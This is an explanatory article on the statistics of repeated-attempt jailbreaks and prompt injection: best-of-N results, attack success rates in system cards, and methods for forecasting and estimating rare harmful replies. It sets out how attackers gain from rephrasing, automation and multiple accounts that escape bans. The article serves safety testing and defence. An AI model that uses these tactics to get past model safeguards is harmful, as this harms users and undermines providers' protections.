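These figures show that the failure rate per attempt varies widely between requests. If it were the same for every request, 41% after 100 attempts would imply a rate of about 0.5% per attempt, and more than 99% of requests would have produced a failure within 1,000 attempts. But more than a fifth had not produced one after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues also found that most models tended to fail soonest on the same requests. When they ranked the requests by the number of attempts needed to produce a failure, the rankings for different models typically had correlations of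 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means an identical order.

The 41% may be somewhat too high. Hughes and colleagues estimated the average result for each number of attempts by reshuffling each request's recorded attempts 100 times, rather than repeating the whole experiment. If each record ended at its first harmful reply, a request that first failed on attempt 1,000 would count as failing within 100 attempts in a tenth of the reshuffled records. Reshuffling doesn't change the figure for 10,000 attempts.

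### Repeating a request or varying it

The jump from 0.6% to 41% reflects both more attempts and varied wording. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues sent each request 500 times unchanged at temperature 1 and compared the results with 500 varied attempts. On three text models, varied attempts succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests, 3.5 to 22 times as many as repeating the same wording, so repetition alone must have succeeded on about 3% to 19%.

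Repeating a request unchanged can elicit a harmful answer for a larger share of requests than that. In the test of 50 requests described earlier, about 42% had received at least one harmful answer after 100 attempts each, so the result depends a good deal on the model and the requests.

Varying the wording would beat plain repetition even if the average variation worked no better than the original. Suppose a request has ten wordings, nine that never work and one that works 10% of the time. Someone who picks one wording at random and repeats it has at most a 10% chance of ever succeeding. Someone who picks a wording at random for every attempt has a 1% chance of success each time, and so a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Repetition usually wastes attempts on a wording that never works, just as it wastes attempts on hard requests when a list has only a few easy ones.

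This fits the conclusion of Hughes and colleagues that the changes worked by adding variety, not because any particular change was special. They found no significant link between the kind of change and the content of the request. When they showed the models successful and unsuccessful prompts, the models' responses identified no difference between the two.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" also reports results for the varied attempts at temperature 0, where the changes in wording are almost the only source of variety, apart from the small numerical noise described earlier. On text, the success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by between 0.7 percentage points, for Claude 3 Opus, and 27.7 points, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Repeating the same prompt 500 times at temperature 0 barely raised the success rate. Running a product at temperature 0 therefore protects fairly well against people who repeat a prompt,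 but much less against people who rephrase it.

### Prompts that worked once

A prompt that has produced a harmful reply often fails when it is sent again. Hughes and colleagues sent each of their successful prompts another 100 times at temperature 1. On average, the prompts worked again 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. These figures come from the paper's section on the experiment, while its introduction gives a single figure of about 20%. For text, the average ranged from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts either worked nearly every time or failed nearly every time.

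A rerun rate of 30% is far above the failure rate of a typical attempt, partly because prompts with a high success rate were the most likely to work the first time. Some weak prompts also worked the first time by chance.

Hughes and colleagues call this reliability "notably limited", but that doesn't hinder an attacker much. A prompt with a 30% success rate works again after about three attempts on average. The low reliability is a bigger problem for a developer who tests a published prompt only once, because the model will refuse 70% of the time. Ten refusals in a row would be much better evidence that the prompt doesn't work, since a prompt with a 30% success rate would produce them only about 3% of the time.

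### Attempt counts in system cards

Some developers now report attack success rates after different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Most of these figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction. The harm differs from that of a chatbot answering a dangerous question, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same.

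The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rates for rival models were as high as 92%. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, controlled a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

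Newer results are much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers up to 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The last column below shows what the formula would give if every scenario had the same failure rate on one attempt.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Largest number reported | Formula for that number |
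|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | not given | 78.6% (200 attempts) | nearly 100% |
| Claude Fable 5, Gray Swan | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% (15 attempts) | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% (15 attempts) | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% (15 attempts) | 1.0% |

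The last row uses the unrounded rate for Fable 5.1, which is five successes in 7,124 runs (about 0.07%). The table is a poor measure of progress between Opus 4.5 and the later models because Gray Swan updates its attacks as models change. On the newer benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

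Another set of tests in the Fable 5.1 card shows that successes are spread unevenly across scenarios. An automated attacker got 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded on 2.68% of attempts and broke 27 scenarios at least once. If every scenario had had that success rate, the attacker would have broken practically all 40. In a similar test of computer use, five of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario out of 14.

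Part of the unevenness may come from Anthropic's filters, which pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, so the figures are for the two models combined.

Reporting both rates also changes how effective a safeguard looks. Anthropic repeated the coding test with a stronger attacker, with and without software that checks incoming material for hidden instructions.

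| Coding test | Successful attempts, no check | With the check | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts, no check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, weaker attacker | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The check stopped about four out of five of the stronger attacker's successful attempts, but it protected almost no scenarios when that attacker had 200 tries. A similar reduction lowers the risk from repeated attempts far more when the success rate per attempt is already low. By the formula, cutting θ from 50% to 10% leaves ASR@200 at practically 100%, while cutting it from 0.1% to 0.02% lowers ASR@200 from 18% to 4%.

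Few developers publish figures like these. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and at 1 and 200 for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test with known attacks. Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta's results did not show how attack success grew with the number of attempts. A reader can't compare a single score with Anthropic's figures without knowing how many attempts it represents.

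### Rate limits, bans and filters

ASR@N is calculated as if nobody stops the attacker, but companies try to by limiting how many requests an account can send, banning accounts that keep asking for forbidden things, and running filters that block harmful replies before the user sees them. Anthropic calls its automated coding and computer-use tests "deliberately permissive" because the attacker in them gets many attempts and practises on the same scenarios the test uses. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and each attempt makes detection more likely. Hughes and colleagues also switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, arguing that anyone misusing the models would do the same, but an attacker can't switch off a filter that the provider controls.

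A simple calculation shows how much bans can matter. Suppose that after every refused attempt, the provider bans the account with probability d. Each attempt then either succeeds, with probability θ, or ends in a ban, with probability (1 − θ)d, or allows another try. The chance of success before a ban is

θ / [θ + (1 − θ)d]

With θ = 1% and d = 5%, the attacker succeeds only 17% of the time, even with no other limit on the number of attempts. With θ = 0.01%, the chance is 0.2%. The provider can't raise d very far, though, because models also refuse some harmless requests, and the people who send them would lose their accounts too.

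By the same calculation, bans can fail against an attacker with several accounts that the provider can't link. With ten such accounts, the attacker has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once at θ = 1%. Attempts are also cheap. Hughes and colleagues calculated that running their method with up to 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. An attacker can also automate thousands of attempts and run them in parallel, as *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* points out, so a rate limit on each account slows them down less than it might seem.

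Prompt injection attempts are even easier to spread out, because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each AI agent that reads it has a 0.1% chance of following the hidden instruction, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, though each user receives only one suspicious email. The risk to any particular user is still 0.1%. For an attacker who will take any victim, N is the number of inboxes, but for one who wants a specific person's data, it is the number of malicious emails that person's agent reads.

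How well a filter holds up against repeated attempts depends on whether its mistakes vary between attempts. If it misses a random tenth of harmful replies, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. If it reliably blocks a certain kind of content, more attempts to get that content don't help. Results from real products show both patterns. Safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6 only reduced the success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none did with the strongest set on.

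Published figures can also understate the risk, because θ depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with another kind of attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate fell from about 6,000 to 274. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) made a similar point about a public challenge to trick an AI assistant, in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the success rate of that mix of attempts below about 0.05%. Someone with a better method could succeed more often, and Willison still advises against using such a system where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

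## Can results from a hundred attempts predict results from thousands?

A test with 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests can take as many as 1.59 million replies, and a grader has to label every one. A hundred attempts at each request take 15,900, so a reliable forecast from the smaller test would save a lot of work. Forecasting is hard because it depends on the requests that got no harmful reply in the first hundred attempts. Only those can raise the attack success rate further, and a hundred refusals look the same whether the model would give a harmful reply once in 300 attempts, once in 30,000 or never.

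### Fast decay for each request, slow decay for the list

A request is unbroken if no attempt at it has produced a harmful reply. If each attempt independently has probability θ of producing one, the chance that the request is still unbroken after N attempts is (1 − θ)ᴺ, which falls exponentially with N.

A list of requests with varying failure rates behaves differently. For example, half of the requests in a long list might have θ = 10%, a quarter 1%, an eighth 0.1%, and so on.

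| Attempts | Unbroken, requests with θ = 1% | Unbroken, requests with θ = 0.1% | Unbroken, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 0.005% | 8% |

The unbroken share of the whole list halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, even though each request's chance of remaining unbroken decays exponentially. A thousand attempts break nearly all the requests with θ well above 0.1% and very few of those with θ well below it, so the unbroken share after N attempts is roughly the share of requests with θ below 1/N. Because the unbroken share falls by the same factor each time N grows tenfold, it follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to N^(−α) for a fixed exponent α. In this list α is 0.30, because 10^(−0.30) is about one half.

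Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the unbroken share follows a power law with exponent α if the density of θ across requests is proportional to θ^(α−1) close to zero. Under mild conditions, a true power law also implies that kind of density. The rest of the distribution hardly matters when N is large, because only the very hard requests are still unbroken.

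They checked this on small open models' attempts at 128 maths problems and on attackers' repeated attempts at the 159 harmful requests used by Hughes and colleagues. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts, and the average failure rates mostly followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than a power law. Attackers succeeded on every request against this model within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the fall in the average.

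### Extending a straight line

A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the simplest forecast extends that line. Hughes and colleagues fitted

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are constants. The left-hand side is close to the unbroken share once most requests have broken. They fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and read off the success rate at 10,000 for text, or at 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts missed the measured rates by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). They were accurate for models with low final success rates and consistently too low for those with high ones.

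A forecast that is off by four or five percentage points is good enough for many purposes, but this one needed 1,000 attempts per request and covered only ten times as many. Hughes and colleagues also suggest, from the shape of the curves, that repeated attempts may eventually succeed on any request, though they say confirming this would take much longer runs. The formula can't show whether they are right, because it is built to approach 100% as attempts increase.

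Fitting a line also makes poor use of the data, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. They recommend first fitting the distribution of θ, the chance that a single attempt at a request gets a harmful reply, and then calculating the curve from it. If a request gets no harmful reply in 1,000 attempts, its θ is probably below about 0.3%, and the share of such requests helps estimate how much of the distribution lies near zero. In simulations, this approach estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of line-fitting. However, the simulated data were designed to follow a power law, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods perform on real data that don't.

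### Fitting a Beta distribution to the counts

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (January 2026) turns this idea into a practical method called SABER. SABER assumes that failure rates across a list of requests follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the same family used earlier as a prior. The method has three steps.

The tester begins by making n attempts at each request and counting the harmful replies, k. Next comes the choice of the α and β that make all the counts together most probable. For one request, the probability of k harmful replies is

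P(k) = C(n, k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which makes the Beta distribution's probabilities add up to 1. A cruder method would calculate k/n for each request and fit the Beta distribution to those shares. That would treat a request with no harmful replies in 10 attempts as if its θ were exactly zero, while the formula allows for the luck of the draw.

The last step calculates ASR@N from α and β. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is a product of N fractions:

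1 − ASR@N = β/(α + β) · (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) · … · (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt also fails, given that all the earlier ones did. The fractions approach 1 because each refusal adds 1 to β, as in the Bayesian update for a single prompt. The longer a request's run of refusals, the lower its θ is likely to be. For large N, the product is close to a power law with exponent α.

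If the tester has already measured ASR@n, the forecast can start from that measurement. The result is the anchored formula, which was the most accurate version in most of the paper's tests:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Only α matters here. The formula takes the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts and shrinks it by the power law.

The paper's simulations use α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that show how much this differs from a list of equally hard requests. The average failure rate on one attempt is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%.

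| Attempts | ASR@N if θ follows Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N if every request has θ = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

After 100 attempts, 26% of requests would still be unbroken, whereas a tester who knew only the 9.1% and assumed every request had that rate would expect almost none. The expected θ of these unbroken requests is 0.4/104.4, or about 0.4%. The anchored formula multiplies their share by (100/1,000)^0.4, or 0.40, and forecasts that 89% of requests will be broken by 1,000 attempts, which matches the exact figure.

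### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic graders. They picked 100 attempts per request at random from the 10,000 in their records, forecast ASR@1000, and compared the forecast with the full data. The 12 errors listed in the paper average 1.66 percentage points, although its introduction gives the mean as 1.25.

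The comparison method, which had a mean error of 12.04 points, estimated each request's θ as k/n and its chance of breaking within N attempts as 1 − (1 − k/n)ᴺ. A request with no harmful replies in 100 attempts then has an estimated θ of zero and is predicted never to break. Any request with at least one has an estimated θ of at least 1%, and the formula makes it practically certain to break within 1,000 attempts. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost the same as the rate measured at 100. In the Beta example, it would stay at 74% however large N became.

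SABER is clearly better than that, though its average error makes it look slightly more accurate than it is, because in five of the 12 combinations the true rate at 1,000 attempts was above 98%, which leaves little room for error. The largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% against a true rate of 88.6%. That forecast implied that 17.5% of requests would remain unbroken, when the true figure was 11.4%, so it overstated the number of holdouts by about half. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the worse direction for a safety test because it understates the risk, and the paper notes that its remaining errors tend this way.

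These forecasts were also tested under ideal conditions, because the requests, attack, model and grader stayed the same and only the number of attempts changed. The paper leaves the most expensive frontier models to future work.

### When the exponent keeps rising

If the exponent grows with N, a forecast based on a fixed exponent will be too low. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) argues that it does grow. The paper borrows a picture from physics, in which a harmful reply has to cross a barrier. Each request has a basic barrier, and each variation of the request adds a random extra one. Five numbers describe the whole list of requests: the average and spread of the basic barriers, the average and spread of how much the variations help, and the correlation between the two.

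In Biroli's model, the logarithm of θ roughly follows a bell curve across requests, so θ has a lognormal distribution. This makes very hard requests rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the share of requests still unbroken falls with an exponent that keeps growing instead of settling on one value.

Biroli tested this mainly on 400 harmful requests and two of Alibaba's small open models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. On the 7B model, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100 and 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter grader, the values were lower (0.13, 0.24 and 0.65) but also rose.

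With the values fitted to the 7B model, Biroli's formula gives about 37% of requests still unbroken after 100 attempts, 7% after 1,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. A tester who measured the exponent as 0.49 at 100 attempts and assumed that it stayed there would expect 12% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000, and so would underestimate the success rate. This may also be why Hughes and colleagues and SABER mostly forecast rates that were too low.

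Biroli fitted the five-number model to runs of up to 100 variations and compared its forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 attempts per request. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, its forecasts of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both tested models, compared with about 1.6 and 1.9 for a Beta distribution. The five-number model also did better with the stricter grader, and when Biroli fitted it to half of the requests and predicted the other half.

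The result is good evidence about the shape of the curve and weaker evidence that a small sample can predict results at 10,000 attempts. Biroli drew 300 replies to each of the 100 variations, so the fit used 30,000 replies per request, three times as many as the 10,000-attempt run it was forecasting. On the 3B model the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Their accuracy differed only when fewer than 0.1% of requests were unbroken, which is less than one request in a list of 400. The models are small, and most of the experiments varied the request by changing numbers inside the model, which someone using a commercial chatbot can't do.

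Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually changes to exponential decay. Biroli attributes this to the list's finite length, because once all the other requests have broken, the average follows the hardest one. If the hardest requests on the imaginary list had θ = 0.01%, almost none would remain unbroken after 100,000 attempts, while the power law would still predict 4%. A forecast far beyond the tested range therefore depends on a few requests for which the test provides almost no information.

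### Lists that a smooth curve does not fit

The Beta distribution takes only a limited set of shapes, and in SABER's own checks it fit poorly in 3 of the 12 combinations. In July 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported a clearer failure in *Depth, Not Breadth*, when they tried to extend results for 100 requests with 100 attempts each. They fitted a Beta distribution plus a separate share of requests that never fail. Before trusting the forecast for 1,000 attempts, they compared the fitted curve's success rate at 100 attempts with the rate they had already measured.

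| Model | Measured ASR@100 | ASR@100 from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.0% | 9.3% |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the failure rates had two humps, with one group of requests that caused failures on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely did. A single Beta distribution cannot fit both groups well, so they drew no conclusion beyond 100 attempts. They fitted the curve with a simpler technique than SABER's, which may account for some of the gap.

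The anchored formula would have hidden this problem. It passes through the measured ASR@100 by construction, but its exponent still comes from the fitted distribution. If the fitted shape is wrong, the forecast matches the measurement at 100 attempts and then rises at the wrong rate. A tester who uses the anchored formula should also check the unanchored curve against the data.

Requests that the model always refuses cause a different error. A Beta distribution assigns zero probability to θ = 0, so its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If the model always refuses 10% of the requests and θ for the rest follows Beta(0.4, 4), the success rate is 66% at 100 attempts and 80% at 1,000, and it can never exceed 90%. The SABER paper gives an extended formula with such a ceiling, but the ceiling is hard to estimate from 100 attempts, because a request with θ = 0.01% will almost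 always produce 100 refusals too.

False alarms push the forecast the other way, because over thousands of attempts even a request that never gets a harmful reply can be counted as broken. On the 20 hardest requests, Biroli hand-checked 97 replies that only the looser grader had flagged and found that just 2 were harmful. The far end of that curve, where the forecast matters most, therefore largely reflected the grader's mistakes.

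### What a tester can extrapolate

Forecasts for fewer attempts than the tester has made need no assumption about the distribution. If a request gave k harmful replies in M independent attempts, its chance of breaking within N of them, for any N up to M, has the unbiased estimate

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

The fraction is the chance that N attempts picked at random from the M would all be harmless. Averaging one minus this fraction over the requests gives ASR@N for the list. Zhang and colleagues and Biroli both use this method, which estimates ASR@10 from 100 recorded attempts better than looking only at the first ten.

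ASR@1000 cannot be lower than ASR@100 for the same requests, attack, model and grader, so the measured rate is a lower bound for larger numbers of attempts, though a rate measured on a small sample has its own uncertainty. The evidence supports forecasting to about ten times as many attempts as the tester has made, with an expected error of a few percentage points on a list of 100 or more requests, but there is much less support for forecasting to a hundred times as many.

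A tester can check the method on data already collected by fitting the curve to the first 10 attempts and comparing its forecast for 50 or 100 with the measured rate. In two combinations reported in the SABER paper, forecasts for 50 attempts based on 10 were within two points of the measured rate. Failing this check is a good reason not to extrapolate further, but a curve that passes can still give a poor forecast for 1,000 attempts, because the exponent can start to drift later.

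Testing more requests improves the prediction more than making more attempts at each one. In the SABER paper's simulations with 10,000 replies in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 replies to each of 1,000 requests. On the real data, cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the mean error from 1.7 points to 2.9.

The larger test may also take less work than it seems, because a request that has already broken needs no further attempts. In the Beta example, 26% of the requests, or about 42 on a list of 159, are unbroken after 100 attempts. Taking those to 1,000 attempts needs about 37,800 more replies, or fewer if testing stops at each request's first harmful reply. Taking the whole list to 1,000 would need 143,100.

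Forecasts of the success rate are much steadier than forecasts of the number of attempts an attacker needs. Turning the anchored formula around gives the number of attempts at which the success rate reaches a target τ:

N ≈ n · [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

In the Beta example, a 95% success rate takes about 6,400 attempts. With 159 requests, the standard error of α is roughly 0.04, so values from 0.32 to 0.48 are plausible. Over that range, the forecast for ASR@1000 moves only from 87% to 91%, but the number of attempts needed for 95% ranges from about 18,000 down to 3,200. A claim such as "an attacker would need 6,400 attempts" is far more precise than the test can support.

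The forecast applies only to the list as a whole. In the example, about 60% of the requests still unbroken at 100 attempts will break by 1,000, but the forecast doesn't identify which ones. It also assumes that every attempt is a fresh draw from the same mix, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from each refusal or accounts that the provider bans partway through. Forecasting failures on requests outside the test is a separate problem.

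A tester also can't use an α from another study, because, like the fitted priors described earlier, it is specific to one set of requests, model, attack and grader. In the SABER paper, α for GPT-4.1 mini was 0.16, 0.37 or 0.99 depending on the attack, with the same requests and grader. Ten times as many attempts would leave 69% of the unbroken requests unbroken at the lowest of these values and 10% at the highest. Biroli's five numbers also changed with the grader and with the kind and strength of the variations, though the general shape of the curve stayed the same.

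## How can harmful replies too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

A harmful reply that occurs once in a million replies will almost never turn up in a safety test. But at that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day gives one harmful reply a day on average, and has a 63% chance of giving at least one on any given day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported volume of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, where the same rate would mean about 2,500 harmful replies a day. This rate is an average over everything people send. Most messages are harmless, so the real number depends on how often people ask dangerous questions as well as on how the model answers them.

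Counting harmful replies is a slow way to measure such rates. By the rule of three, a tester needs about three million harmless replies in a row to show that θ for a single prompt is below one in a million. Researchers have looked for faster methods. One is to make harmful replies more common in the test and correct the estimate for that change. Another is to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to a much larger number of prompts.

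### What 10,000 replies per request uncovered

Angell and colleagues first measured how much ordinary tests miss. They sent five open models the 313 StrongREJECT requests in plain wording, without trying to trick the models, and collected one greedy reply and 10,000 replies at temperature 1 for each request. A grader scored each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted replies scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

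| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo 3 7B gave a harmful greedy reply to one of 313 requests, but at least one harmful reply to 56 of them in the longer run. Qwen2.5 7B answered more requests harmfully than Llama 3.1 8B with few replies per request, but fewer after about 1,000 replies per request.

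The last column groups requests with very different failure rates. One harmful reply in 10,000 is consistent with any θ from about 0.0003% to 0.06%, while some requests probably failed hundreds of times. The column may also include false alarms by the grader, which add up over 10,000 replies. Conversely, a request with no harmful replies could still have a θ of up to 0.03%. The test took more than three million replies per model, too many to repeat after every update.

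### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling is an old statistical technique for rare events. The tester draws from a distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues draw replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model they are testing. For each reply x, they calculate p(x), the probability that the original model would write exactly that reply, and q(x), the probability that the less safe version would. Each is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. With k replies and h as the grader's label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the estimate is

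θ̂ = (1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

In ordinary sampling every harmful reply counts as 1. Here it counts as p/q, so a reply that is 2,000 times as likely from the less safe version counts as 1/2,000. The estimate is right on average because q cancels when one sums over all possible replies:

Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x) = Σ p(x) · h(x) = θ

This works only if the less safe version can write every harmful reply that the original can.

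Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some request once in 10,000 times, and a less safe version of it does so 20% of the time, with each harmful reply 2,000 times as likely. Among 500 replies from the less safe version, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful reply, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of the estimate. With 500 replies from the original model, the tester would see no harmful reply 95% of the time, and would need about 1.25 million replies to get the same precision.

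The gain in practice was much smaller, because an actual less safe version of the model makes some harmful replies far more likely and others only slightly more likely. Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than with ordinary sampling, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also tested the method on sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and made-up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. It worked for both, but helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer.

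The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinarily sampled replies per request. If a request's true rate of harmful replies is one in 10,000, a sample that size contains one harmful reply on average and none 37% of the time. They left requests with no harmful replies out of the comparison. Even when ten of the 10,000 replies are harmful, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.048% to 0.18%.

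A tester also needs the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, both to make the less safe version and to calculate how likely the original model was to write a reply that it didn't write. Developers have the weights of their own models, and anyone can download those of open models, but outside testers of Claude, GPT or Gemini don't have the weights and usually don't have the token probabilities either.

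A test of this kind also causes many failures on purpose, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes may be dangerous if the failures are severe. The risk is manageable when the output is text on the tester's own computer, but testing an agent that can delete files or send emails would require a sealed-off environment.

### When the estimate looks better than it is

Importance sampling can also go wrong without any sign. Suppose the original model has two possible harmful replies to a request, with probabilities of 0.006% and 0.004%, so θ is again one in 10,000. The less safe version gives the first reply 20% of the time but the second only 0.001% of the time. In a test of 500 replies, the second has a 0.5% chance of appearing, so nearly every test produces an estimate of about 0.006%. When the second reply does appear, it counts as 4, which adds 4/500 to the estimate and makes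 it about 80 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a single test is unlikely to come close.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

(standard error / θ)² = (1/k) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the less safe version's replies that are harmful. D measures how much the two models' mixes of harmful replies differ, and is zero if the mixes are the same. In the first example, r is 20% and D is 0, so the standard error is 9% of θ. In the second, D is about 3,200 and the standard error is more than five times θ. Making the model less safe raises r, which lowers the standard error, but it can also raise D, which increases it.

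A tester can't measure D reliably, because the replies that contribute most to it are the ones the less safe version hardly ever writes. In the second example, the 500 replies would include about 100 harmful ones that all count the same, so the sample would look ideal. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester can't use such a sample to certify that the less safe version covers the harmful replies missing from the sample.

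One study tested its own form of importance sampling on more than 300 events whose probabilities could be established separately, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, a very small and old model, it used 128 replies per estimate, and about 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 16 of the true value. That is impressive precision for so few replies, but software can check these events exactly, which makes their probabilities easier to estimate than the probability of a harmful reply.

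Liu and colleagues retested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama 3.1 8B, using five runs of 1,024 replies for each request. The table compares that method's average estimates with those from Liu and colleagues' own method, weighted ensemble sampling, for one request from each of three categories.

| Category | Rate from 10,000 ordinary replies | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
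|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The older method's errors range from 31% to 129%, compared with 14% to 26% for the new one. But the less safe version in this retest was hardly less safe than the original model, and it gave harmful replies to the disinformation request slightly less often, 2.3% of the time. These failures are also common enough for ordinary sampling, which would find about 27 harmful disinformation replies in 1,024. The retest shows that importance sampling depends heavily on how well the less safe version is tuned, but it is weak evidence about how the two methods compare on rare failures.

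Weighted ensemble sampling draws only from the original model. It generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to turn out harmful. It then copies replies in small, high-risk groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each group's total probability stays the same and is divided among its current members, so the estimate is still right on average. The most accurate version groups replies by the model's internal signals, which again requires the weights. A simpler version uses only the grader's scores, but the tester must still be able to continue half-written replies.

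Drawing from the original model also lets the tester regrade the same replies if the definition of harm changes. A version of the model built to produce one kind of harm may almost never produce another kind. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after sampling, estimates that relied on a separate distribution were off by about 60%, while weighted ensemble estimates that used internal signals were off by less than 3%.

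Nazeri and colleagues calculate a minimum for θ that involves no statistical uncertainty. They search for harmful replies to a prompt and add up the exact probabilities of the different ones they find. If two harmful replies have probabilities of 0.002% and 0.001%, θ must be at least 0.003%, however the search found them. The minimum is valid as long as the grader is right that these replies are harmful. A low minimum isn't evidence of safety, though, because the search may have missed most of the harmful replies.

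### Forecasting the riskiest prompt in a large deployment

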